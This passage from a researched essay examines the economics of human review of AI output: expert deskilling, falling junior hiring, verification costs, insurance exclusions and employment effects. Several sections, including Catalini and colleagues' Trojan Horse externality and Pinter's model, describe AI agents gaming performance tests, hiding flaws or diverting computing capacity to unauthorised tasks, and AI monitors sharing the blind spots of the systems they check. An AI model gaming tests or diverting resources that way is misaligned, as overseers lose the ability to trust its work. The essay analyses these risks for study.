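An experienced referee in Nevada can spot a wrong citation partly because they have written many rulings themselves. If the AI tool drafts every ruling, the state could run short of competent reviewers. Experienced referees may lose skill because they no longer draft, and new referees may never gain it because the tool handles the simple cases they would have learned from.

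An expert's skill might slip within months, but the expert has learned the task once and can practise it again. A lack of trained newcomers could go unnoticed for a decade, until experienced staff retire, and training replacements would then take years.

### Experts who stop practising

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

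*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

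The study compared two periods without assigning doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those centres had just had an unusually good quarter.

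With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3 percent, also lower than before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered. But a change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

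*Augmentation or erosion*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish study. Later work has not confirmed the loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards. These figures are uncertain enough to allow for a modest loss of skill, but hardly for one as large as the Polish estimate.

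This was not a strict replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, is closer to the Polish design because doctors worked in rooms with and without AI over the same three years. It found that detection without AI did not decline. A letter responding to the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that the doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI, and suggests that the AI may have drawn their attention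 to trivial growths. That would be a reason to worry about how doctors work when they use AI, but it would not show that their unaided skills had declined.

The evidence for lasting skill loss in colonoscopy is therefore weak. But even a temporary loss would matter, because a hospital needs its doctors' unaided skill most when the AI fails. In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI. Simulation is safer where AI finds more disease, because no patient has to go without the AI. A Nevada referee could keep in practice by drafting one ruling in ten from scratch.

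### Newcomers who never start

Practice sessions can't help people who aren't hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for signs of this hiring problem in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 revision follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, in a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and compares employment by age.

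Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

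Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed group. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, while the rate at which they left or lost jobs fell. This gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. So firms are hiring fewer people who could learn to check AI's work, while keeping those who already can.

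Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and critics including Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet suggest the rise as an alternative explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. In a separate comparison of the most and least exposed groups, adjusting for interest rates changed the gap only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and may miss effects on office work. But the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked.

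Technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic and later cuts can explain only part of the pattern, which persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. They also estimate that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and then fell by about 30 points. The end of the pandemic boom can explain 13 points of that fall, but not the remaining 17 or so.

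Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9 and leaves it only marginally significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university, so the adjustment could remove part of AI's effect. That is possible, but some other shock to graduate jobs could have produced the same data.

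The payroll sample may also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed groups. Between 2022 and 2024, that gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the patterns descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much of them AI caused.

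Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior*, interviewed six senior software engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates. The interviews suggest that AI could reduce the need for juniors through "absorption", in which senior engineers use AI to take over the small fixes and routine coding that once went to beginners. The sample is tiny and came from the researchers' own networks, so it can illustrate the mechanism but not show how common it is.

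### Why firms may train too few people

A firm that needs experienced reviewers in ten years has some reason to train them now. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, explains why that reason may be too weak. Enrique Ide, co-author of the model of AI in hierarchies, here studies tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that people can't fully write down. The model works as follows:

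1. Everyone works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Novices are all alike and have no savings, while experts differ in skill.
2. Each expert needs a fixed amount of routine work done. Machines do some of it and novices do the rest, and each expert needs more than one novice.
3. A novice learns by working beside an expert, and later becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.
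4. There are as many novices as experts, so there are not enough novices for everyone. The most skilled experts attract them, and the other experts produce nothing.
5. The next generation therefore learns only from the better experts, and skill rises over time.

Suppose there are as many novices as experts, and each working expert needs two novices, so the best half of experts train all the novices. A better machine then takes over a quarter of the novices' work, and each expert needs only 1.5 novices. Output rises immediately, because the machine is more productive and the novices it frees allow more experts to work. But the best half of experts now train only three-quarters of the novices. The remaining quarter learn from less skilled experts who previously trained nobody, and these novices will later pass on what they learned.

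In the long run, output in the model grows each generation by the factor

growth factor = (novices per expert)^θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptional skill is more common. With θ at 0.5, growth per generation falls from 41 percent to 22 percent when the number of novices per expert falls from 2 to 1.5. Every novice still has a job, so employment figures would not reveal the problem.

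Novices pay for the best training places by accepting lower wages, but wages can't fall below zero. Novices also can't borrow to pay more, because a lender can't verify tacit knowledge or repossess it. Suppose a place with a top expert would raise a novice's later earnings by $300,000, and replacing the novice with a machine would save the expert $20,000. The novice would pay $20,000 to stay, but already works for nothing and has no money. The expert therefore chooses the machine, and the loss extends to everyone the novice would later have trained. Loans or subsidies for training would directly address novices' lack of money.

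Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves experts enough supervision time to run more projects, because the best of them may then train more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but that evidence doesn't yet show where the displaced juniors go. The basic model also assumes that people learn only from an expert they work with. Ide cites some support for the importance of such contact. In research by Emanuel and colleagues, young engineers who worked near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

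### Giving juniors work the AI cannot do

In Ide's basic model, any routine work beside an expert teaches a novice. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, a working paper revised in October, makes a harsher assumption. People become seniors only by practising, without AI, on tasks that AI cannot do. The supply of new seniors then depends on three quantities multiplied together:

new seniors ∝ number of juniors × share of their work done without AI × share of tasks AI cannot do

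Suppose a firm keeps the same number of juniors, but they do only half their work without AI instead of all of it, and the share of tasks the AI can't do falls from 40 to 20 percent. The firm then produces a quarter as many new seniors as before. If juniors hand all their work to AI, the firm produces none.

In Catrinescu's main simulation, the firm has fewer seniors than it needs from 2032. Lost output grows from 1.5 percent in 2035 to 9 percent in 2050. The junior share of the workforce rises from 58 to 66 percent by 2035, because juniors with AI take over work that once needed a senior. A firm could therefore employ many young people and still fail to train its future reviewers.

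Catrinescu's remedy is "frontier apprenticeship", in which the firm deliberately gives juniors some of the work that AI cannot do. The juniors do it unaided and are answerable for the result. This immediately lowers the value of the work, since a junior with 60 percent of the required skill delivers 60 percent of the value. In the simulation, it is the only measure that brings the number of seniors back to within 2 percent of what the firm needs. In Nevada, a new referee might work without the tool on cases where the law is unclear. A senior referee would have to check those rulings to protect claimants from the newcomer's mistakes.

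The dates are unreliable as forecasts because they depend on how fast AI takes over tacit work, which Catrinescu calls the model's least identified parameter. The model also leaves out loss of skill among seniors. A firm that trains nobody could hire seniors from elsewhere, but this would not increase the total number available.

Some employers may see a business case for training anyway. Catrinescu cites IBM's announcement that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff. But IBM moved those jobs away from coding and towards work with customers, so it is unclear whether they train people to check AI-written code.

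### Learning with AI

Both models would be too pessimistic if people could learn just as well by working with AI. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Catrinescu describes, suggests that whether they can depends on how the AI is set up. The researchers randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students to practise with unrestricted AI, with a version that withheld solutions and prompted them to work things out, or without AI. Compared with practising without AI, unrestricted access improved practice results by 48 percent but lowered results on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17 percent. The restricted version improved practice results by 127 percent and did not harm exam results, but it did not clearly improve them either.

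A trainee may also learn from checking AI's suggestions. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who trained in colonoscopy with AI and three who trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have looked for longer, perhaps because frequent alerts had made them thorough. This result is the opposite of what Catrinescu's assumption predicts. But with three doctors in each group, one or two unusually good ones could account for the difference, however many patients they saw.

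The Norwegian trial is less encouraging. Its seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 percent of examinations before using AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, and almost none of the improvement remains once the analysis adjusts for which doctor did each examination. The doctors had not become worse, but it is not clear that they learned anything lasting from the AI.

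Future reviewers may still need expertise, even if directing an AI agent requires less of it than doing the work. AI helps beginners produce more, but producing an answer is different from judging one. In customer support research that Catrinescu cites, productivity rose by 34 percent among the least experienced workers and by 14 percent on average. Catrinescu also cites work by Sarkar in which experienced developers accepted more of an agent's suggestions than less experienced ones and got output closer to what they had asked for. With simpler autocomplete tools, the less experienced developers accepted more. A plausible reason is that an agent needs clear instructions, which are easier to give if you know the work.

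People without that knowledge may also fail to notice that they lack it. Catrinescu describes five experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues in which people answered difficult questions and could say "I don't know". In one of them, "I don't know" made up 35 percent of responses without AI and 1 percent when AI advice appeared automatically. The researchers chose questions on which the advice was almost always wrong, so the result shows a danger for a reviewer who has never learned the work and meets a rare error, rather than how people behave with a good system.

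### What a shortage of supervisors would look like

A fall in junior hiring could lead to a shortage of competent reviewers, but it doesn't show that one already exists. If reviewers were already scarce, employers would struggle to fill senior posts and would offer more money for them. Catrinescu reports that Indeed had 14.7 percent more senior job advertisements in May 2026 than a year earlier and 7.5 percent fewer entry-level ones, which could be an early sign of scarcity. But people with more than ten years' experience made 30 percent of applications for entry-level jobs, more than any other group, which suggests that experienced workers are still available. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also did not find large differences in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI, although their data leave out bonuses and shares.

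Other data would give earlier warning:

- **Unaided performance.** A deployer could give its reviewers the same kind of test every year, with known errors and no AI. Falling scores among experienced staff would point to lost practice. Low scores among people who joined after the AI arrived would point to poor training.
- **Progression.** Employers could record how many newcomers can review difficult cases alone after, say, five years. If Ide is right, they should also record whom those newcomers worked with.
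- **Retirement.** The number of qualified reviewers due to retire in the next decade, set against the number in training, would show whether replacements are on their way.

Pay and vacancies may look healthy for years after training has collapsed. Catrinescu's simulated firm first runs short of senior staff in 2032, when someone no firm hired at 23 in 2024 would be only 31.

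## Cost: when a firm pays for checking

Even where competent reviewers are available, a firm may decide not to pay them. Leaving aside any correct outputs that reviewers spoil, a firm gains from reviewing an output if

e × d × b × H > c

where e and d are, as before, the AI's error rate and the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output. H is the total harm an error does, b is the share of that harm the firm itself bears, and c is the verification cost, which is what it costs to have a competent person establish whether the output is right. For society as a whole b is 1, because somebody bears all of the harm.

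Suppose a company uses AI to write boiler repair instructions for its customers. Two percent of the instructions contain an error that does $2,000 of damage. An engineer who earns $60 an hour can check a set of instructions in 12 minutes, at a cost of $12, and corrects three-quarters of the wrong ones. Each check therefore prevents $30 of damage on average (0.02 × 0.75 × $2,000), which is well worth $12. But most customers blame the boiler or never complain, so the company pays for only a tenth of the damage and saves just $3 from each $12 check.

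Over 100,000 sets of instructions, the company saves $900,000 by skipping review, but society as a whole, including the company, is $1.8 million worse off.

| AI error rate | Damage prevented per check | Company's saving per check | Who gains from a $12 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150 | $15 | Company and society |
| 2% | $30 | $3 | Society only |
| 0.5% | $7.50 | $0.75 | Neither |

Review is worth its cost to the company only if the error rate is above 8 percent, but it is worth its cost to society at any rate above 0.8 percent. Below 0.8 percent, the engineer's time costs more than the damage it prevents, so a firm that stops checking isn't necessarily shirking.

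A company that followed this rule would check everything at an error rate of 8.1 percent and nothing at 7.9 percent. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models the separate interests of a worker and an institution, also finds that a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can abruptly switch delegated work from checked to unchecked.

### The Catalini, Hui and Wu model

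Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. The core of the model is as follows:

1. Every task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Firms want to automate a task once this cost is below the wage of a person doing it.
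2. Every task also has a verification cost, equal to wage × feedback delay / experience. The feedback delay is the time it takes for the truth about an output to emerge, which ranges from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for an investment in a start-up. An experienced reviewer can often judge without waiting that long.
3. The verification budget is the most a firm will pay to have a task checked. People can affordably check a task if its verification cost is below that budget.
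4. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can affordably check.
5. The measurability gap is the share of tasks agents can do cheaply, minus the share people can afford to check.

The feedback delay raises the cost of checking even when the review is short, because the reviewer stays responsible until the outcome is known. For example, an investor may approve a deal in a day but remain responsible for it for ten years.

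Checking can cost more when the reviewer is more experienced. If a reviewer with twice a colleague's experience checks twice as fast but earns two and a half times as much, each check costs 25 percent more. Catalini and colleagues think this could happen with top experts, whose pay may rise faster than their speed.

The two cost limits divide all tasks into four zones. The counts in this table and the roof example are invented, but the other three tasks appear in the paper.

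| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example | Tasks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Writing a short piece of code | 35 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a program so large that nobody can afford to audit every line | 35 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking roof | 15 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing a new start-up to invest in | 15 |

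In this economy, agents can cheaply do 70 tasks and people can afford to check 50, so the measurability gap is 20 percentage points. But 35 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. The gap understates the problem because it also subtracts the 15 tasks that people can afford to check but agents can't do cheaply. The paper acknowledges that the danger comes from the tasks in the runaway risk zone, not from the gap itself.

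### Why the model calls human review unstable

Catalini and colleagues call the human-in-the-loop arrangement "dynamically unstable" because it undermines the conditions it depends on. Computing power can grow much faster than the supply of experienced reviewers. Reviewers also help to automate their own work, since every correction they make can become training data. A reviewer who refuses to share their expertise gains little, because a competitor will probably sell the same knowledge. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". The decline in junior hiring also threatens the supply of future experts.

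In the paper's simplified version, experience eventually settles at a level proportional to the time people spend doing the work or practising it. If that time halves, so does experience, and with wages and feedback delays unchanged, the verification cost doubles. The engineer's $12 check would cost $24. Simulated practice, or tools that reveal errors sooner, would lower the cost again, so the model predicts that human review will shrink, though not necessarily end, unless somebody pays to maintain it.

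A firm may have little reason to pay for checking. In the model, it sets its verification budget by weighing the cost of checks against the liability it expects for unchecked output. It spends more if liability is higher and less if its agents are better behaved. If it faces no liability, the budget falls to the lowest feasible level. This is the same problem as the boiler company's, with b close to zero.

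The model also implies that a firm that pays for its own errors will want to spend more on checks when it deploys more agents, because it has more to lose. That complicates the argument that growing output makes review a formality.

Firms also have a reason to underspend on checking because they pay the full cost but get only part of the benefit. When one firm checks its AI carefully, it produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that its rivals can use.

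The harm that firms leave to others is what the paper calls the "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a cost that falls on outsiders). The output looks productive at first, like a program that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. The model measures it as

harm left to others = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × amount of agent labour

where alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people intended. Halving the misalignment therefore reduces this harm by as much as halving the unchecked share. Safer AI can partly replace checking, even in a model whose main message is that checking is indispensable.

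### How well the model holds up

The paper estimates none of these quantities from data. It also leaves the full mathematics of several extensions, including the firm's choice of budget, to a later version. It cites evidence for some of its mechanisms, such as the fall in junior hiring, but that evidence can't show whether verification costs are rising, or how fast.

Part of the result comes from how the model defines verification. In its total of human and machine labour, any check that can be measured, such as an automatic test of code, is classed as execution. Verification is then whatever nobody has yet managed to measure, so it is bound to look scarce and hard to automate. If a law firm buys a program that finds invented court cases, most people would say that checking had become cheaper. In the model's terms, the machine has taken over more execution, and verification is as hard as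 ever. The paper isn't consistent about this, because its formula for verification costs treats a programming error that a computer reports in milliseconds as an example of easy verification.

The model also assumes that only verified agent labour adds to useful output. That assumption is too strong for the boiler company, since 98 percent of its unchecked instructions are right and customers can follow them. Unchecked work is riskier but still has some value, so review does not set a strict ceiling on what an economy can gain from AI.

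The assumption that human checking stays expensive fits some kinds of work better than others. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI greatly reduced radiologists' reading workload, although it can take years to learn whether a scan was read correctly. Catalini and colleagues allow for tools that make reviewers more productive, but they claim such tools won't keep up with the falling cost of producing output. A single trial can't settle whether they are right.

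They are most sceptical of using AI to check AI. If both systems have the same blind spots, the second will approve the first one's mistakes and the firm will feel safer than it is. The model represents this as a penalty "much greater than 1" on how fast alignment decays, but gives no estimate of its size. Suppose the boiler company buys an AI checker that costs ten cents per use and corrects 60 percent of wrong instructions. Each use saves the company $2.40, so the checker pays for itself, which the engineer did not. The error rate falls to 0.8 percent, and an engineer's check would then prevent only $12 of further damage, exactly what it costs. But if the checker really corrects just 20 percent of errors, the error rate is 1.6 percent. An engineer's check would then prevent $24 of damage, but nobody would know that it was worth buying.

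Experimental results on AI checking are mixed. The classifier that outperformed Anthropic's testers shows that an AI check can be far better than a human one. But the experimenters had planted the dangerous commands, so the experiment couldn't show whether the classifier would miss the same errors as the agent. The earlier test of AI reviewers gives more direct evidence on that question. Only a reviewer from a different model family significantly improved accuracy, which supports both the worry about shared errors and the paper's advice to use different model families for checking.

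The model does not apply this penalty to human reviewers, though they often repeat the AI's mistakes too, as radiologists did when they saw wrong suggestions. A fair comparison would estimate how much each kind of reviewer's errors overlap with the AI's.

Another theoretical model suggests that firms do not always buy too little checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to make diversion less rewarding. Each owner estimates the profit from verification at current wages. But when every firm verifies more, useful production expands and competition for workers raises wages, so each owner gains less than expected. If diversion posed no wider danger, firms would spend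 slightly too much on verification.

In Pinter's full model, diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. Extra verification lowers that risk, but the benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect. Welfare does rise if all firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. Pinter's model has no more empirical support than Catalini's, since its parameter values come from asking four language models for plausible numbers. Still, it shows that the conclusion that firms underinvest in checking depends on a model's assumptions, even when their AI can harm others.

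### Judgment as the scarce complement

Other economists expect better AI to make human judgment more valuable. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, treat AI as a tool that people use to improve a piece of work step by step. A worker who spots a possible improvement makes it and looks for another, and the process ends when the worker can't find one. If γ is the chance of spotting an improvement each time, and M is the net gain from making it, then

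expected value of the whole process = γM/(1 − γ)

Suppose a design tool raises M from $100 to $200. A designer with a γ of 0.5 goes from producing $100 of value to $200, and one with a γ of 0.8 goes from $400 to $800. The tool doubles what each produces, so the better designer's lead grows from $300 to $600.

Agrawal and colleagues call this ability to see what could be better "opportunity judgment", and in their model it always complements the tool. "Payoff judgment", knowing what to do in a given situation, complements it less reliably. A doctor who knows the right treatment for each disease benefits from an AI that improves diagnosis, but the AI also leads the doctor to put less effort into diagnosing. If effort falls too far, the benefit disappears. Full automation requires somebody to write the judgment into the system in advance, so in this model better tools can make full automation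 less likely.

Catalini and colleagues reply that agents will acquire much of this judgment themselves as they keep learning. They add that a person who can judge one agent's output can't do the same for a hundred agents at once. The second argument is stronger because it would hold even if agents never acquired that judgment.

The two sides are partly discussing different work. A designer who sees how to improve a product is deciding what to make, while a reviewer decides whether to accept something already made. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates these tasks and argues that people would still have to specify what they want even if automatic checking were perfect, because being able to check an answer doesn't tell you what the correct answer is. Scarce judgment may therefore keep designers valuable without giving a firm any reason to pay for reviewers.

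Even under the more hopeful account, firms won't necessarily use human judgment wherever it helps. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) found in an earlier model that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. The boiler company does the same when it forgoes a $30 benefit to save $12.

### Liability and insurance

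The boiler company would pay for review if it bore at least 40 percent of the damage, since $12 is 40 percent of $30. Liability law can raise the company's share directly, and insurance can then change how much of that liability the company itself bears.

Many businesses have general liability insurance, which pays if they injure somebody or damage property. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Fenwick, a law firm, says the general liability exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that includes any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including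 text and code. The exclusion could well apply to a kitchen flooded because of bad AI repair instructions.

The exclusion is optional for insurers, and another law firm, Jones Day (2026), notes that other policies, such as those for cyber incidents or professional errors, may still cover some AI losses. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use three of the ISO forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Carrier Management (2026) to expect "rapid adoption" of some version, but said nobody yet knew how broad the exclusions would be. Fenwick compares this with cyber risk, which insurers first covered without mentioning it, then excluded, and later covered under separate policies.

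An exclusion strengthens the case for review, but perhaps not by much. If the boiler company has full cover at a flat price, the insurer pays all the compensation, so a check saves the company nothing. With the exclusion, a check saves the company $3 in expected compensation, which is still less than the $12 the check costs. An insurer that prices each risk accurately can't offer a discount of more than $3 without losing money, because a check reduces expected claims by only that much. Either arrangement makes the company bear its legal liability, but not the nine-tenths of the damage that customers absorb.

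Exclusions matter more when one error could ruin the firm, because its owners may pay for checks that cost more than they save on average. But a company with $5 million can lose only that much, even if it causes $50 million in harm, so the threat of a very large loss affects a small firm less than the size of the harm would suggest.

Insurers can also demand safeguards before they offer cover. Catalini and colleagues describe an AI voice agent that ElevenLabs launched with insurance in February 2026. To get cover, ElevenLabs had the agent certified through simulated attacks, which gave insurers evidence of how often it fails. This certification tests the system and doesn't require a person to approve what the agent says on each call. According to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini expects such guarantees to become a business in themselves,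 with the profits going to firms that understand AI's risks well enough to take them on.

### What customers will pay for

The boiler company's customers bear nine-tenths of the damage, so a check is worth $27 to them. They should be willing to pay $12 more for instructions that an engineer has reviewed, which would solve the company's problem without a change in the law, but they can't tell reviewed instructions from unreviewed ones. A rival could skip the review, claim to have done it and charge less.

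*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes how a market can lose careful producers. When telling careful work from careless work costs buyers more than they gain from it, they stop trying. Careful producers then get the same price as everyone else while paying more to produce, and some leave the market. Careful work becomes rarer, which gives buyers even less reason to look for it. The argument is theoretical, and it applies best where quality is hard to see even after the purchase. It applies less well where failures are obvious, as when a bad plumbing repair floods a kitchen, because customers can warn others.

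Catalini and colleagues propose tamper-proof digital records showing how an output was made and who approved it, and expect buyers to pay extra for them. Catalini founded MIT's Cryptoeconomics Lab, so the remedy comes from his own field. Such a record could expose a company that lied about using an engineer, but it could not show that the engineer had read the instructions before approving them.

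Large customers have more power because they can write their demands into a contract and test whether the supplier meets them. Nevada, for example, put an accuracy requirement in its contract for Google's tool. But a supplier can meet an accuracy target with better AI and no reviewers, so a customer who wants a person to check each output has to ask for that separately and pay for it.

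## Jobs: how much employment oversight preserves

A company that wants a person to check its AI's work has to employ someone to do it. But checking work usually takes much less time than doing it, so the same number of people can keep their jobs only if there is much more work to check.

### The headcount condition

Suppose a team used to produce V0 outputs a year by hand, at T minutes each. AI now produces V1 outputs a year, and reviewers spend t minutes on each of a share q of them. The old work took V0 × T minutes and the new work takes V1 × q × t. If people work the same hours as before, the company needs as many of them only if

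V1 × q × t ≥ V0 × T, so V1/V0 ≥ T/(q × t)

The table shows how much the volume must grow when the work used to take 60 minutes.

| Minutes per review | Growth needed if people review everything | Growth needed if people review a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 times | 20 times |
| 6 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 60 times | 600 times |

If a company has 100 workers who each take an hour to produce an item, then uses AI to double its output and has people spend six minutes reviewing each item, it needs 20 workers. If they review only a tenth of the items, it needs two.

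Careless review therefore preserves very few jobs, even if the law requires a signature on every output. If Cigna's doctors cut a four-minute review to the reported 1.2 seconds, denials would have to grow 200-fold to keep the same number of doctors busy.

The condition is too strict for jobs that include work the AI doesn't touch. If each output also needs r minutes of such work, the growth required falls to (r + T)/(r + q × t). In the earlier Nevada example, a referee hears an appeal for two hours and then spends half an hour checking a ruling that used to take four hours to write. If rulings were the referees' only work, the number of appeals would have to grow eightfold to keep every referee. With the hearing included, it has to grow 2.4-fold. The hearing, which involves no AI oversight, takes up two of the two and a half hours a referee now spends on each appeal.

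### When demand grows enough

Cheaper work can attract more customers. The elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If ε is constant and the price falls to 1/k of its old level, the volume people buy grows by a factor of k^ε.

Suppose people review all of the AI's output, each review takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, and the price also falls to a tenth. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, customers buy ten times as much and every job survives. If it is 0.5, they buy about 3.2 times as much, and 32 jobs out of 100 survive. The price may well fall by less than the labour does, because it also has to cover the AI, other costs and a profit. If the price falls only to a fifth, the elasticity has to be at least 1.43 for every job to survive.

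Demand can grow that much where cost has kept people from buying. A shop that never paid to translate its customer reviews may translate all of them once translation costs almost nothing. In other work, such as unemployment appeals, the volume doesn't depend on cost.

At 10 percent a year, volume takes about 24 years to grow tenfold, and the growth needed changes if the AI improves in the meantime. A company that comes to trust its system may halve the time per check or review half as many outputs, and either change doubles the growth needed.

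The jobs argument is therefore in tension with the argument about review capacity, because the growth in output that would keep reviewers employed could also overwhelm them. If the company hires reviewers in step with its output, it preserves the jobs and keeps the workload manageable. If it shortens the checks instead, it loses both the jobs and the quality of the review.

### Radiologists and translators

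In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) describes what happened instead. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before, and struggled to fill vacancies for qualified doctors. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. (Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same decade.)

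Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites research at three hospitals in which they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. Suppose AI cut this reading work by 44 percent, as it did in the Swedish mammography trial. A radiologist's total work per patient would fall by about 16 percent, and the number of patients would have to grow by 19 percent to keep everyone employed. If reading were the whole job, the number of patients would have to grow by 79 percent. When hospitals moved from film to digital images, radiologists worked faster, and demand grew as other doctors ordered more scans.

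None of this proves that checking AI keeps radiologists employed. In 2025 most of them still read scans the usual way, with AI helping on particular tasks. Their success in the job market is evidence that demand can outpace a modest gain in speed, but it is weaker evidence that demand could outpace a tenfold one.

Translators fit the pattern in the headcount condition much more closely, because many now correct a machine's draft (post-editing) instead of translating from scratch. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets with different levels of Google Translate use. Translator employment grew more slowly where use was higher. They estimated that without machine translation there would have been about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023. The occupation did not collapse, but the estimate mostly covers years before chatbots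 could translate.

Pay may fall before employment does. The Society of Authors, a British union for writers and translators, surveyed its members in 2024. Among the translators who answered, 36 percent said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. Members who had lost work were probably more likely to answer, so these shares may be higher than in the profession as a whole.

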